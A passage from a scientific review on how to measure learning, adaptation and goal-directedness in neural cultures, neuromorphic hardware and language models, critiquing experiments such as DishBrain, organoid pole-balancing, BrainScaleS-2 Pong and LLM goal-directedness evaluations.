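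The DishBrain team (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentience" in a modest, technical sense. The original paper defines it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. The team also pointed out that researchers have published at least 71 definitions of intelligence, and proposed that papers include glossaries.

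A glossary would help specialists, but it would not stop other readers from taking "sentience" to mean the capacity to feel. The technical definition is also so broad that the simulated bioreceptor in Kagan's later three-class paper would arguably meet it.

The reply also conceded that the original introduction had left out relevant earlier work. The DishBrain paper claims to be the first to show adaptive, goal-directed behaviour in a dish. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes an older experiment in which cultured neurons learned to keep a simulated aircraft stable by controlling its pitch and roll.

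### Organoids balancing a pole

Robbins and colleagues grew cortical organoids from mouse stem cells and connected them to a virtual cart with a pole hinged on top. The task resembles balancing a ruler on your palm. Pulses to two input neurons encode the pole's angle, and the firing of two output neurons sets the force on the cart. An attempt ends when the pole tilts more than 16 degrees.

The software trains the organoid only between attempts. If the average time over the last 5 attempts falls below the average over the last 20, the software sends rapid pulses to other neurons in the organoid. In adaptive training, a reinforcement learning algorithm picks a pair of neurons, favouring pairs whose past stimulation was followed by an improvement. In random training, the software stimulates five neurons in random order. After each 15-minute cycle, the organoid usually rests for 45 minutes.

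Robbins and colleagues called a cycle proficient if its 90th-percentile attempt lasted more than 20.5 seconds. They based this threshold on the top 1% of results from the best random controller they simulated. The table gives the results from their December 2024 preprint, which covers 16 organoids and 38 experiments.

| Training | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 4.4% |
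| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive only | 141 | 45.4% |

*Cell Reports* published the study in February 2026 with nearly the same figures. UC Santa Cruz, the team's university, reports success rates of 4.5% for random training and 46% for adaptive training in *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task*. These figures compare two types of training, though they could be misread as results from before and after training. They also come from different kinds of experiment, since the organoids that produced the 46% rate received only adaptive training.

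The fairer comparison is from when the conditions alternated, with 4.4% for random training and 22.8% for adaptive training. But random training used five neurons at a time and adaptive training used two, which might explain part of the gap. Replaying one organoid's adaptive pulses to another would be a better control.

This study is stronger evidence of change in living tissue than the Doom demonstration. The only software that learned was the program that chose the training pulses, and it did nothing while the organoid was balancing the pole. So if an organoid balances better late in a cycle than early on, the tissue has probably changed.

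The algorithm still did much of the searching. A piano tuner also tries small adjustments and keeps the ones that work, but the piano does not learn. Unlike a tuner, the algorithm does not set any connection directly; its pulses make neurons fire, and the tissue's own plasticity presumably changes the connections. But the experimenters chose the goal. UC Santa Cruz quotes Keith Hengen, a biologist who did not take part, as saying that the tissue has "no goals to pursue".

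The experimenters' choice of neurons mattered too. If an organoid never balanced the pole for 10 seconds in its first cycle, they picked different input and output neurons. The strength of direct connections, measured before training, accounted for about 45% of the variation in best performance across 30 experiments. Some organoids may therefore have done well mainly because their wiring already suited the task.

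ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* reports that the organoids' performance fell back to its baseline after the 45-minute rest. This makes them harder to classify, because a change that disappears within 45 minutes might be a temporary change in the rule, or it might be a slowly fading state, which would fit Class II. In the preprint, good cycles also tended to cluster over several hours, which suggests that the tissue drifts between more and less trainable conditions.

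### Separating plasticity from drift

Other researchers have looked for lasting changes directly, without a game. By 2006, six papers had reported that strong stimulation changed how cultures fired or responded. Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2006) knew of no other group that had published a confirmation, so they tried related methods in *Searching for plasticity in dissociated cortical cultures on multi-electrode arrays*. They ran 112 experiments on 18 cultures of rat neurons.

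Each experiment compared three hours of recording: a control hour, then a baseline hour, then a final hour after the strong stimulation. A change from the baseline hour to the final hour counted only if it was larger than the change from the control hour to the baseline hour. Suppose a culture bursts 100 times in the control hour, 110 times in the baseline hour and 121 times after stimulation. Without the control hour, the stimulation would appear to have caused a 10% increase, but the culture was already speeding up at that rate.

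In 28 experiments, the team stimulated several electrodes strongly and counted bursts. Only one experiment showed a significant effect, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. In another series, they mapped how the whole culture responded to pulses at each electrode. The maps changed in striking patterns after stimulation, but they had changed just as much between the two hours before it.

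Bursts caused most of these false patterns. A pulse typically evoked 10 to 100 spikes across the chip, but often more than 500 if it set off a burst. If an ordinary response is 50 spikes and a burst is 600, a site that triggers bursts with 4 of its 20 pulses averages 160 spikes per pulse. If it triggers 5 bursts with 20 pulses in the next hour, the average rises to about 188, a meaningless increase of 17%.

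In one method that did work, the team repeatedly stimulated one electrode and then a second 5 milliseconds later. Afterwards, responses to the first electrode were stronger and responses to the second were weaker, and drift could not explain the difference. Many synapses behave this way, strengthening if they are active just before the receiving cell fires and weakening if they are active just after.

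The original paper credited this success to extra stimulation that had suppressed the cultures' spontaneous bursts. In a *Correction*, Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2007) explained that they had mixed up two datasets, and that the successful cultures had received extra magnesium instead. Magnesium also suppresses bursts, but it partly blocks the NMDA receptor, so one might have expected it to make plasticity harder to produce. The positive result comes from eight experiments on four cultures.

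In *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks*, Le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten (2010) repeated one of the earlier methods and got more encouraging results. They stimulated a culture until it gave the desired response and then stopped. On average the response improved significantly, although the method did not seem to work in some experiments. The connections they inferred from the cultures' firing changed much more than they did after a similar period of random stimulation or no stimulation.

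*Engineering Neuronal Network Connectivity Through Precise and Scalable Electrical Modulation* tested pairs of pulses 5 milliseconds apart in slices of mouse brain. One order strengthened responses and the reverse order weakened them, while 168 unstimulated pairs of sites stayed stable. The result is clear, but slices keep the brain's own wiring and usually survive for only a few hours.

There is still no standard way to produce lasting change in a neural culture. *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* lists reports of success with stimulation at rates from 0.2 to 20 pulses a second. *In Vitro Studies of Neuronal Networks and Synaptic Plasticity* says that whether cultures can learn is controversial, partly because their activity keeps changing by itself. The evidence suggests that stimulation can cause lasting change, but not reliably, and often the change is smaller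 than the culture's spontaneous drift.

### A three-class test for a culture

The three-class paper tested simulated devices with smooth waves, which are a poor choice for a culture because a single burst can swamp the response. Brief, identical pulses work better. Researchers can then test for memory fairly easily by sending pairs of pulses, varying the gap between the two, and checking whether the response to the second pulse depends on the gap. Wagenaar and colleagues noted that a culture is less likely to burst again for about a second after a burst, which suggests that cultures have memory and belong at least in Class II.

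Testing for adaptation takes longer. A reasonable protocol would be:

1. Before the experiment, choose six stimulating electrodes and ten recording electrodes. Define the output as the number of spikes 10 to 50 milliseconds after a pulse. List the synaptic strengths as the rule, and treat anything that fades within an hour as state.
2. Send one pulse every five seconds, taking the six electrodes in turn, so that each gets 120 pulses an hour. Continue for two hours to measure drift.
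3. Apply one of the treatments below for 20 minutes.
4. Repeat the same pulses for two more hours, and again the next day.
5. Analyse responses with and without bursts separately, and count each culture once, however many electrodes or sessions it contributes.

| Group | Treatment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | Pong with the usual feedback | Main test |
| Yoked | A recording of another culture's stimulation | Shows whether the culture's own actions matter |
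| Probes only | No stimulation except the test pulses | Measures drift |
| Firing blocked | The yoked recording, plus a drug that stops spikes | Detects direct effects of the current |
| Plasticity blocked | The yoked recording, plus an NMDA blocker | Tests whether synaptic change is responsible |

Each drug also needs a group that receives it without the recording, because washing out a drug can itself change a culture, and this brings the total to seven groups.

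The 120 repeats average out noise. If the standard deviation of single responses equals their mean, averaging 120 of them gives a standard error of about 9% of the mean. More pulses per hour would reduce the error but could alter the culture. When Wagenaar and colleagues stimulated an electrode once a second for an hour, the culture's responses to that electrode weakened.

Extra pulses cannot make up for having too few cultures. Researchers need about 17 cultures per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two groups, and about 64 per group for a difference of half a standard deviation. Seven groups of 17 add up to 119 cultures, far more than the 20 that played in DishBrain's main experiment or the 16 organoids in the pole-balancing preprint. Researchers could use fewer cultures by giving each one several treatments on different days, if the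 effects of one treatment faded before the next.

A culture would count as Class III if the closed-loop and yoked groups both changed more than the probes-only group, the change lasted more than an hour, and both drugs prevented it. If the change faded within minutes, memory would be enough to explain it. Class III does not require a larger change in the closed-loop group than in the yoked group, but that difference would be more relevant to agency.

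Among the experiments described here, the paired-pulse series by Wagenaar and colleagues comes closest to this design. It used identical probes, measured drift and found a change across the following hour, but it did not block firing or plasticity during the treatment. Robbins (2025) has published the data and code from the pole-balancing study, which might also help. The pole passes through the same angles many times in a cycle, so other researchers could check whether the organoids' responses to a given angle changed more during trained cycles than during untrained ones.

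The class assigned to a culture may be the least informative result of such a test. Experiments on single cells have already shown that individual synapses in culture can strengthen or weaken with use, and one adaptive component is enough to put a whole culture in Class III. The test would be more useful for finding out whether a particular pathway, such as the one from the sensory electrodes to the paddle, adapts more than it drifts.

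## Measuring neuromorphic chips

Researchers can stop some neuromorphic chips, save their connections and start again from the same point, which makes it much easier to separate adaptation from drift. They cannot do this with a neural culture, and they have hardly more control over other neuromorphic chips than over living cells.

### Three families of hardware

Digital spiking chips, such as Intel's Loihi 2, represent neurons as numbers. At each time step, the circuits update a stored voltage for each neuron and send a spike if the voltage passes a threshold. Measuring such a chip is much like measuring software, although reading many values at every step slows the chip down.

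Mixed-signal chips combine digital parts with analogue circuits, in which a physical voltage represents a neuron's membrane voltage. On BrainScaleS-2, which Heidelberg University developed, the connection strengths are whole numbers from 0 to 63, so researchers can save and reload them exactly. The neurons are harder to inspect. According to *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023), the membrane voltage is the only analogue property of a neuron that engineers can record directly on the older BrainScaleS-1, so they have to infer other properties from it, such as how long a neuron rests after a spike.

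Self-assembled memristive networks have no designed circuit. A typical network consists of thousands of randomly scattered silver nanowires, each with a thin polymer coating. Where two wires cross, a voltage can make silver ions form a conducting filament through the coating, and the filament gradually breaks up when the voltage drops. Researchers connect to the network through a few electrodes and cannot see individual junctions.

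| Family | What researchers can read | What they can freeze | Does a run repeat exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Any stored number | All connection strengths | Yes, with the same starting state, inputs and random seeds |
| Mixed-signal | Spikes, connection strengths and some voltages | Connection strengths, but not the analogue circuits | No, because of electrical noise |
| Self-assembled | Voltages and currents at a few electrodes | Almost nothing | No, because of noise and leftover filaments |

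### Mismatch, noise and fast clocks

Analogue neurons with the same design behave differently because manufacturing is imprecise. *Control of criticality and computation in spiking neuromorphic networks with plasticity* (Cramer, Stöckel and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments on a BrainScaleS-2 prototype whose 32 neurons were not individually calibrated. Their membrane time constant, which determines how quickly the effect of an input fades, averaged 1.6 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 1.0. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues, 2018) reports that calibrating each neuron can bring it within 5% of its target. The differences between neurons are constant, so they matter more when researchers compare two chips than when they compare one chip before and after stimulation, where the differences largely cancel out.

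Noise also changes a neuron's response from one trial to the next. Wunderlich and colleagues repeatedly sent a neuron the same 20 spikes, and the number it fired in response varied. *DelGrad* (2024) reports noise on all timescales on BrainScaleS-2, and models part of it as neuron settings that shift between experiments. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) found that most of the variation left after calibration on BrainScaleS-1 came from the analogue memory that stores neuron settings. An experimenter who tests only once before stimulation and once after could mistake a shift in these settings for adaptation.

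BrainScaleS-2 runs about 1,000 times faster than biological neurons, and BrainScaleS-1 about 10,000 times faster. Papers usually report results in biological time, so a rate of 10 bits per second on BrainScaleS-2 may be 10,000 bits per second on a laboratory clock. The speed makes slow drift easier to avoid, because a long experiment can finish before the room temperature changes much. Ten minutes in the laboratory correspond to almost a week of biological time on BrainScaleS-2.

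### Pong with learning switched on and off

Wunderlich and colleagues taught a 32-neuron BrainScaleS-2 prototype a simplified version of Pong, in which the paddle follows the ball. The playing field has 32 columns. The ball's column determines which set of connections carries 20 input spikes to the neurons, and the paddle heads for the column of whichever neuron fires most. Perfect aim earns a reward of 1. Each column of error costs 0.3, and an error of more than three columns earns nothing. After each round, every connection changes by

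change = learning rate × (reward − average recent reward for that ball position) × correlation

where the correlation is higher when the neuron's spikes closely follow the input spikes.

After 50,000 rounds, which took about 25 seconds, the team froze the connections and tested the network 100 times. It aimed well enough to catch the ball from 85% of positions, compared with about 21% for random aiming. The team then kept the connection strengths frozen but changed which physical neuron did which job, and performance fell to 47%. After another 50,000 rounds with learning switched on, it recovered to 81%.

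The learned connection strengths compensated for differences between individual neurons, so they were a poor fit once the neurons were swapped. Saved connection strengths are therefore not a complete copy of the system. If researchers load them onto another chip and get a different score, the difference may come from the mismatch between the two chips.

Which of the three classes this chip belongs to depends on the timescale. With learning off, each neuron still adds up incoming spikes while its voltage leaks away, much like the low-pass filter that Kagan and colleagues put in Class II. But if we treat each ball position as one input and each choice of column as one output, the network has almost no memory. A round lasts about 500 microseconds, and the input spikes take up about 200 of them. With a time constant of 28.5 microseconds, less than 0.01% of a neuron's voltage would survive the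 rest of the round. With learning off, the chip is therefore Class II over microseconds and, by the memory criterion, Class I from one decision to the next.

When learning is on, the neurons' spikes help determine how the connections change, and the connections determine how the chip turns its next input into an output. If we treat the connection strengths as the transformation rule, the chip is in Class III. Its performance also improves, so it learns as well as adapts.

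Turning on the learning rule does not guarantee Class III, however. Wunderlich and colleagues also simulated the network in software without noise, and it never got beyond chance. The formula suggests that this is because, without noise, each ball position almost always leads to the same aim and the same reward. The reward then equals its average, so the change is zero. The chip's electrical noise complicates measurement, but it also allows learning by making the chip try different aims.

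### The processor that changes the connections

The learning rule runs on a small general-purpose processor built into the chip. The analogue circuits detect correlations between spikes, but the processor calculates the new connection strengths, stores the average rewards and also runs the game.

If the system's boundary encloses only the analogue neurons and their connections, the program that changes their rule is outside the system, so Koch would not call the network self-modifying. A boundary around the whole chip includes the learning program but also the ball and paddle, leaving the system no environment to act on. The most useful boundary for measuring agency divides the processor's software, with the learning program and average rewards inside and the game outside.

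The published experiment lacks one control that the three-class test needs. Wunderlich and colleagues do not report what happened to the rearranged network if its connections stayed frozen for another 50,000 rounds. A fuller test could use the following steps:

1. Save all 1,024 connection strengths and the 32 average rewards.
2. Freeze the connections, send each of the 32 inputs 100 times and record the spikes.
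3. Play 50,000 rounds with learning on, then freeze the connections and repeat the probes.
4. Reload the saved values and probe again, to see whether the original responses return.
5. Repeat the experiment with the processor calculating every change but not applying it, which keeps the timing and heat nearly the same.

At half a millisecond per round, each set of probes would take 1.6 seconds and the whole test about a minute. Researchers could check whether the neurons' own activity was responsible by raising the firing thresholds so that no neuron spiked. Wunderlich and colleagues warn that the correlation sensors may not read exactly zero when they should, so the connections might still drift slightly.

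### Information storage on BrainScaleS-2

Cramer and colleagues used the 32-neuron prototype to measure active information storage and transfer entropy. They set every connection strength to zero, supplied random input spikes and ran a plasticity rule for 625 seconds of biological time. Then they froze the connections and recorded for 104 seconds. They did this 100 times at each of several input strengths. They set the input strength by varying how many of a neuron's 32 connections carried outside input instead of spikes from other neurons.

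When outside input was weak, the plasticity rule strengthened the connections between neurons and the network came close to criticality. Information storage and transfer both increased. A single neuron's spikes carried information about the input for about 60 milliseconds, compared with 20 when outside input was strong.

More storage did not always help. In one task, a linear classifier used the activity of 16 neurons to count the spikes that had arrived in recent time steps. Networks near criticality did better when the count covered 25 steps but worse when it covered only 5. Cramer and colleagues explain that traces of older, irrelevant input interfere with the shorter count.

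All these scores describe networks with frozen connections, so a high score is not evidence of Class III processing. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the team changed the input strength while plasticity was on. The network eventually performed as well as networks that had developed at the new strength from the start. This took about 50 updates when the network was moving away from criticality and about 500 when it was moving toward it.

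The team also replayed identical input to frozen networks, and the output differed between runs. The differences were largest near criticality, where a small disturbance can spread through the whole network. Researchers may therefore need to repeat a probe more times to detect adaptation in networks with more memory.

*Autocorrelations from emergent bistability in homeostatic spiking neural networks on neuromorphic hardware* (Cramer, Kreft and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment on a version of the chip with 512 neurons. The network's activity could stay correlated with its own past for more than 500 milliseconds, although single neurons had timescales of only about 20 milliseconds. These long correlations arose because the network switched at random between an active state and a quiet one, not because of criticality.

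Researchers often use this kind of correlation to measure how much information a network retains about past inputs, but it can be high even when the network retains none. For example, a lamp that random events switch on or off about once a second has high active information storage, because its current state is a good predictor of its state a moment later, but that state may reveal nothing about any earlier signal. The information that a neuron's spikes carry about past input, which Cramer and colleagues measured on the smaller chip, is better evidence that a network retains such information.

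### Measuring a tangle of nanowires

Milano, Michieletti and colleagues (2025), in *Self-organizing neuromorphic nanowire networks as stochastic dynamical systems*, applied constant voltages to a physical nanowire network. At 1 volt its conductance gradually rose, and at 0.01 volts it fell. They described the changes with the equation

rate of change of g = θ × (g* − g) + noise + jumps

where g is the conductance on a scale from 0 to 1, g* is the level it settles toward at a given voltage, and θ is how quickly it gets there.

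Even after the network had settled at 3.6 volts, its conductance jumped about once every 12 seconds (0.082 times a second). Most jumps were small, but a few were much larger. A one-minute test would include about five jumps, so a sudden change after stimulation would be weak evidence of adaptation unless it happened in many repeats of the test.

The equation never changes, so the network is in Class II, like the single memristor that Kagan and colleagues simulated. This complicates comparison with BrainScaleS-2, where connection strength counts as part of the rule. In a nanowire network it counts as state, although it has a similar function in both.

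Freezing the junctions might show whether this difference matters, but nobody can freeze them all. In the computer model from *Avalanches and edge-of-chaos learning in neuromorphic nanowire networks* (Hochstetter, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), a filament neither grows nor decays within a certain range of voltages. But a voltage across the whole network divides unevenly among the junctions, so it is unlikely to keep them all within that range. The paper also reports that preparing a physical network in exactly the same state twice is difficult because its junctions have long-term memory.

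Physical nanowire networks can still do useful processing. In *Online dynamical learning and sequence memory with neuromorphic nanowire networks*, Zhu, Lilak and colleagues (2023) turned pictures of handwritten digits into voltage pulses, one millisecond per pixel, and sent them into a device with 16 electrodes. A classifier identified 93.4% of test digits using voltages from five electrodes, and 91.6% using voltages from one.

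The learning in this task took place in the classifier, a separate digital program with 39,200 adjustable weights. Linear classifiers can reach about 92% from the original pixels, so the accuracy alone does not show that the nanowires contributed much. The information measurements are better evidence, because at a typical moment the output voltages carried more information about the digit than the input voltage did. A device with memory can do this by combining the current pixel with traces of earlier ones, though no device can add information about the digit beyond what the full sequence of pixels contains.

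In a second task, the team sent digits in the repeating order 1, 4, 7, 5, 1, 4, 7, 9 and reconstructed an earlier digit from the device's later responses. Both 5 and 9 are followed by 1, 4 and 7, so it is impossible to tell from those three digits which of the two came before. Reconstruction of the 9 improved sharply when the program could also use the response to the fourth digit. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to context, but the program could have learned that 9 comes before 1, 4, 7, 5 without the nanowires retaining any trace of the 9. Using digits in random order would remove that clue.

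Measuring transfer entropy inside a network requires the voltage on each wire, which a few electrodes cannot provide. Zhu, Hochstetter and colleagues (2021) therefore simulated a network of 100 wires and 261 junctions in *Information dynamics in neuromorphic nanowire networks*. Information storage and transfer both rose sharply at around 1.2 seconds, when the first conducting path formed between the electrodes. Transfer then fell, while storage stayed high. The simulated networks also performed best on memory and learning tasks when they started near this transition. However, the estimates are less reliable there, even with windows of only 0.1 seconds, because the network's statistics change especially quickly.

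Research on criticality also combines physical and simulated evidence. Hochstetter and colleagues found avalanches, or cascades of switching, in both a real device and a simulation. In the device, the probability of an avalanche fell as a power of its size, with exponent 2.05, and as a power of its duration, with exponent 2.25. If the network is near criticality, average avalanche size should grow as duration to the power (2.25 − 1)/(2.05 − 1), or about 1.2, which is what they measured. Their finding that networks handle complex tasks best at the edge of chaos comes only from simulations. *Characterizing Memristive Nanowire Network Models via a Unified Computational Framework* (2025) lists later evidence that researchers can program critical behaviour in local parts of a network.

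### A simulated agent's score under yoked feedback

None of these hardware experiments produced an agency score. A June 2026 simulation did, and it suggests a control for calculating one on a chip. Han (2026), in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, simulated spiking neurons in ordinary software, not on neuromorphic hardware. The simulated agent has a separate model to predict the result of each possible action. After the agent acts, its agency score depends on how much better the model for that action predicts the result than the best of the other models does.

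The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Condition | Agency score | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.695 | +0.719 |
| Normal, permuted | 0.676 | +0.714 |
| Yoked | 0.676 | +0.003 |
| Shuffled | 0.676 | +0.005 |
| Other only | 0.446 | −0.001 |
| No internal copy of the agent's action | 0.000 | +0.001 |

With yoked or shuffled feedback, the score stayed at 97% of its normal value, but the change in behaviour almost disappeared. The small drop probably had nothing to do with the feedback, because the permuted version of the normal condition had the same lower score and its behaviour changed about as much as usual.

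Han names the yoked and shuffled conditions but does not define them. The full labels refer to a "mobile", perhaps by analogy with experiments in which babies kick to move a toy above their cot. If only the mobile's movements were yoked, the agent's actions could still have had other predictable effects, which would have kept the score high. A score like this measures whether a system can recognise the effects of its actions, but not whether those effects include the outcome that matters for the task or whether the system learns from them.

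In another of Han's simulations, switching off slow, lasting learning barely changed a related score (0.825 compared with 0.828). After Han cleared the agents' memory of individual events, those with slow learning always avoided a harmful action, while those without it never did. This difference in behaviour results partly from the design, because agents without slow learning had little left that could store the lesson. The nearly identical scores are more informative, because they show that such a score can miss whether a system learns lastingly.

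A yoked control would be easy to run on BrainScaleS-2. The processor could replay the rewards from an earlier game of Pong instead of calculating them from the network's current aim. The connections would still change in response to the neurons' spikes, so the chip would remain in Class III, but its aim should not improve. If an agency score stayed the same with replayed rewards, it would not be measuring control over the game.

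## Measuring machine learning models

Anyone with a language model's weights can copy it a thousand times, give each copy a different history, then delete those histories and start again, which nobody can do with a neural culture or an analogue chip. Even with full access, researchers must still decide which of the model's numbers make up its rule and which goal its outputs serve before they can determine how much agency it has.

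### Learning from a prompt

Suppose a prompt gives three examples of a made-up operation: zorp 3 is 10, zorp 5 is 16 and zorp 2 is 7. Asked for zorp 4, a capable language model will answer 13, because the examples fit "multiply by three and add one". Researchers call this in-context learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the model's weights stay frozen throughout and only its hidden states change. Hidden states are the intermediate values the network calculates as it processes the prompt.

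Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a prompt is equivalent to a change in weights. A language model is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer combines the current word with information from the earlier text (the context), and a small conventional network processes the result. Dherin and colleagues showed that removing the context and changing the small network's weights in the right way gives exactly the same output. With only one weight, the required change is

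change = weight × (attention output with context − attention output without it) / (attention output without it)

The amplifier that adds half of its previous input before doubling is a simple version of this. If it receives a 3 after a 3, it outputs 9. An amplifier without memory would also output 9 if its gain rose from 2 to 3, and the formula gives that change: 2 × (4.5 − 3) / 3 = 1. But if the amplifier with memory receives a 1 after a 3, it outputs 5, and the memoryless amplifier would need a gain of 5 to match it.

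The equivalent weights therefore depend on the current input as well as the context. This is also true for language models, so each new word generally needs a different change to the weights. Dherin and colleagues also stress that the computer never calculates these changes. Their theorem is another case in which the same system can be described as having either a changing state or a changing rule. The theorem holds for any prompt, even in an untrained network with random weights, so the equivalence alone is not evidence that a model has learned anything.

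Their experiments are more informative. They trained small models to predict the outputs of linear functions from examples in the prompt. As the number of examples grew, the implicit weight changes reduced the error in much the same way as real training on those examples, and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions. It is less clear whether this holds for models trained on ordinary text. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared the effects of prompting and real training on LLaMa-7B, an early open language model, and found that they changed its outputs differently. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends Dherin and colleagues' mathematics but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

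There are also rival explanations of in-context learning. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes one in which the model in effect uses Bayes' rule to infer which task the examples probably come from. Another involves "induction heads", parts of the attention layers that find an earlier match for the current text and retrieve what followed it. A third involves "function vectors", compact representations of a task that a small number of attention heads pass along. In larger models, in-context learning from a few examples seems to depend mainly on the heads that carry function vectors.

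Researchers could use function vectors to run the freezing test on a language model. They could block the attention heads that carry the vectors and check whether the model can still repeat the examples from the prompt. If it could repeat "zorp 5 is 16" but could no longer work out zorp 4, that would be a reason to treat the function vector as part of the rule and the remaining text as state.

### One model, three boundaries

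Kagan and colleagues' three classes give different results for the same language model depending on where its boundary is drawn.

The narrowest boundary contains only the weights, so the whole prompt, including any earlier conversation, counts as a single input. The model calculates probabilities for the next word and keeps no memory afterwards, so it belongs in Class I.

If the boundary is widened to include the context as well, each new message is an input and the conversation so far is a stored state. The software adds every word the model produces to the text the model processes next, so the model's output becomes part of that state. With fixed weights, this system belongs in Class II. Someone who counts the function vector as part of the rule could put it in Class III, because the model's earlier answers can help set the task.

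The widest boundary includes tools, stored memory and any later retraining. A program that saves notes about its user and loads them into later prompts has a longer memory than an ordinary chatbot, but it isn't necessarily in Class III, because it doesn't need to change any weights. If retraining depends on what the model did, the model and the training algorithm together are in Class III. In reinforcement learning, for example, a grader scores the model's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

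| Boundary | What can change | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Nothing | I |
| Weights and context | The text of the conversation and the hidden states | II, or III if a task representation counts as part of the rule |
| Model, tools, stored memory and retraining | Text, saved notes and weights | III if the model's outputs affect its retraining, otherwise as for weights and context |

Researchers can check where a change is stored by asking the model the same question in a new conversation, after a long exchange, and again after clearing the context. If they also compare the probabilities of possible answers, they avoid mistaking random word choice for a change in the model. With fixed weights and no saved notes, the probabilities must return to their original values once the context is cleared. If they don't, something else has changed, such as a hidden memory file or the model version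 the company is running.

The classes are not very informative about language models, because anyone who knows how a product works can predict its class under each boundary without a test. Measurements of what a model pursues are harder to predict. The models in the following experiments all had fixed weights during testing.

### Separating willingness from ability

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these possibilities. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

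goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allowed, and 0 means it did no better than chance. MEG, which scores how well a goal predicts a system's choices, does not correct for ability in this way.

The tasks involve simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy. For an 8 cm block, a single measurement is typically off by about 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 measurements is typically off by 0.2 cm.

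To estimate ability, Everitt and colleagues tested each model on the parts of the task separately. For example, they asked it only to find the height of one block and recorded its error. They then simulated how tall a tower would be if the model estimated every block's height with similar error and stacked the two that seemed tallest.

With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest two make one of 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures accurately enough, when tested on measuring alone, to reach 17.4 cm, but its towers actually average 16.2 cm. It beats the random average by 1.2 cm when it could have beaten it by 2.4 cm, so it scores 0.5. Another model that also averages 16.2 cm scores 1 if it measures too poorly to have done better.

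Other tasks required a model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or to build those towers. During building, the software sometimes replaced the model's action with a random one or inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. A final task combined measuring, planning and building. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

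Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then started building anyway. Longer prompts can also make models less accurate, but a separate check showed that this did not explain the drop.

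The models ranked similarly in all four tasks. Their ranking also roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, except for the Gemini models. This consistency is some evidence that the score reflects a general property of each model. Ability alone did not determine the ranking. For example, GPT-4o built towers to order almost perfectly but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them.

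The method assumes that models try harder on short tasks than on long ones. If a model also makes little effort when asked to measure a single block, its estimated ability will be too low and its goal-directedness score too high. A low score is also ambiguous, because it reflects only how well the model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing brevity very consistently, since companies may train models to keep their answers short. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the software's responses instead of waiting for them. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the reasoning models and agents that companies sell in late 2026.

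### Looking for goals inside the model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI has published, and also took measurements inside it. The model had to reach a goal square in a grid of text characters, moving one square at a time. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time in 7 × 7 grids, but only 79% in 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the layout of the task and not to incidental features of particular grids.

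The researchers also placed a key in some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest the model learned from its training text that keys lead to progress in games.

Arghal and colleagues looked for an internal map by training probes, which are small classifiers that try to read information from a model's hidden states. The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. Its maps usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions but did not show the walls in much detail. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many mistakes may come from an inaccurate picture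 of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

This is a useful way to distinguish a mistaken agent from an aimless one, but the 58% is hard to interpret without a baseline. Some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance, and comparing the moves with maps decoded from other grids would show how many. Overall, the moves fit the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, so the probe must have missed some information that the model used.

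A probe can also find information that has no effect on behaviour. Arghal and colleagues tested for this by replacing hidden states with those from a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves did not change when they replaced the states in one layer at the positions the probes read, but did change when they replaced them in every layer at once, though only at certain positions in the text. They describe these experiments as preliminary and do not settle whether the information the probes found affects the model's moves.

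Xu and Rivera's classifier for goal-directed policies has a similar limitation when applied to language models. They trained one version of LLaMA-2-7B to predict every word of its training examples and another to predict only one random word in each. The second version was meant to resemble an agent that receives rewards in only a few situations. A classifier could distinguish the two versions by their internal activity, even when they had trained on a different set of maths problems. The training method therefore leaves a detectable trace, but the result doesn't show that this trace is a goal.

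### Giving a model conflicting beliefs

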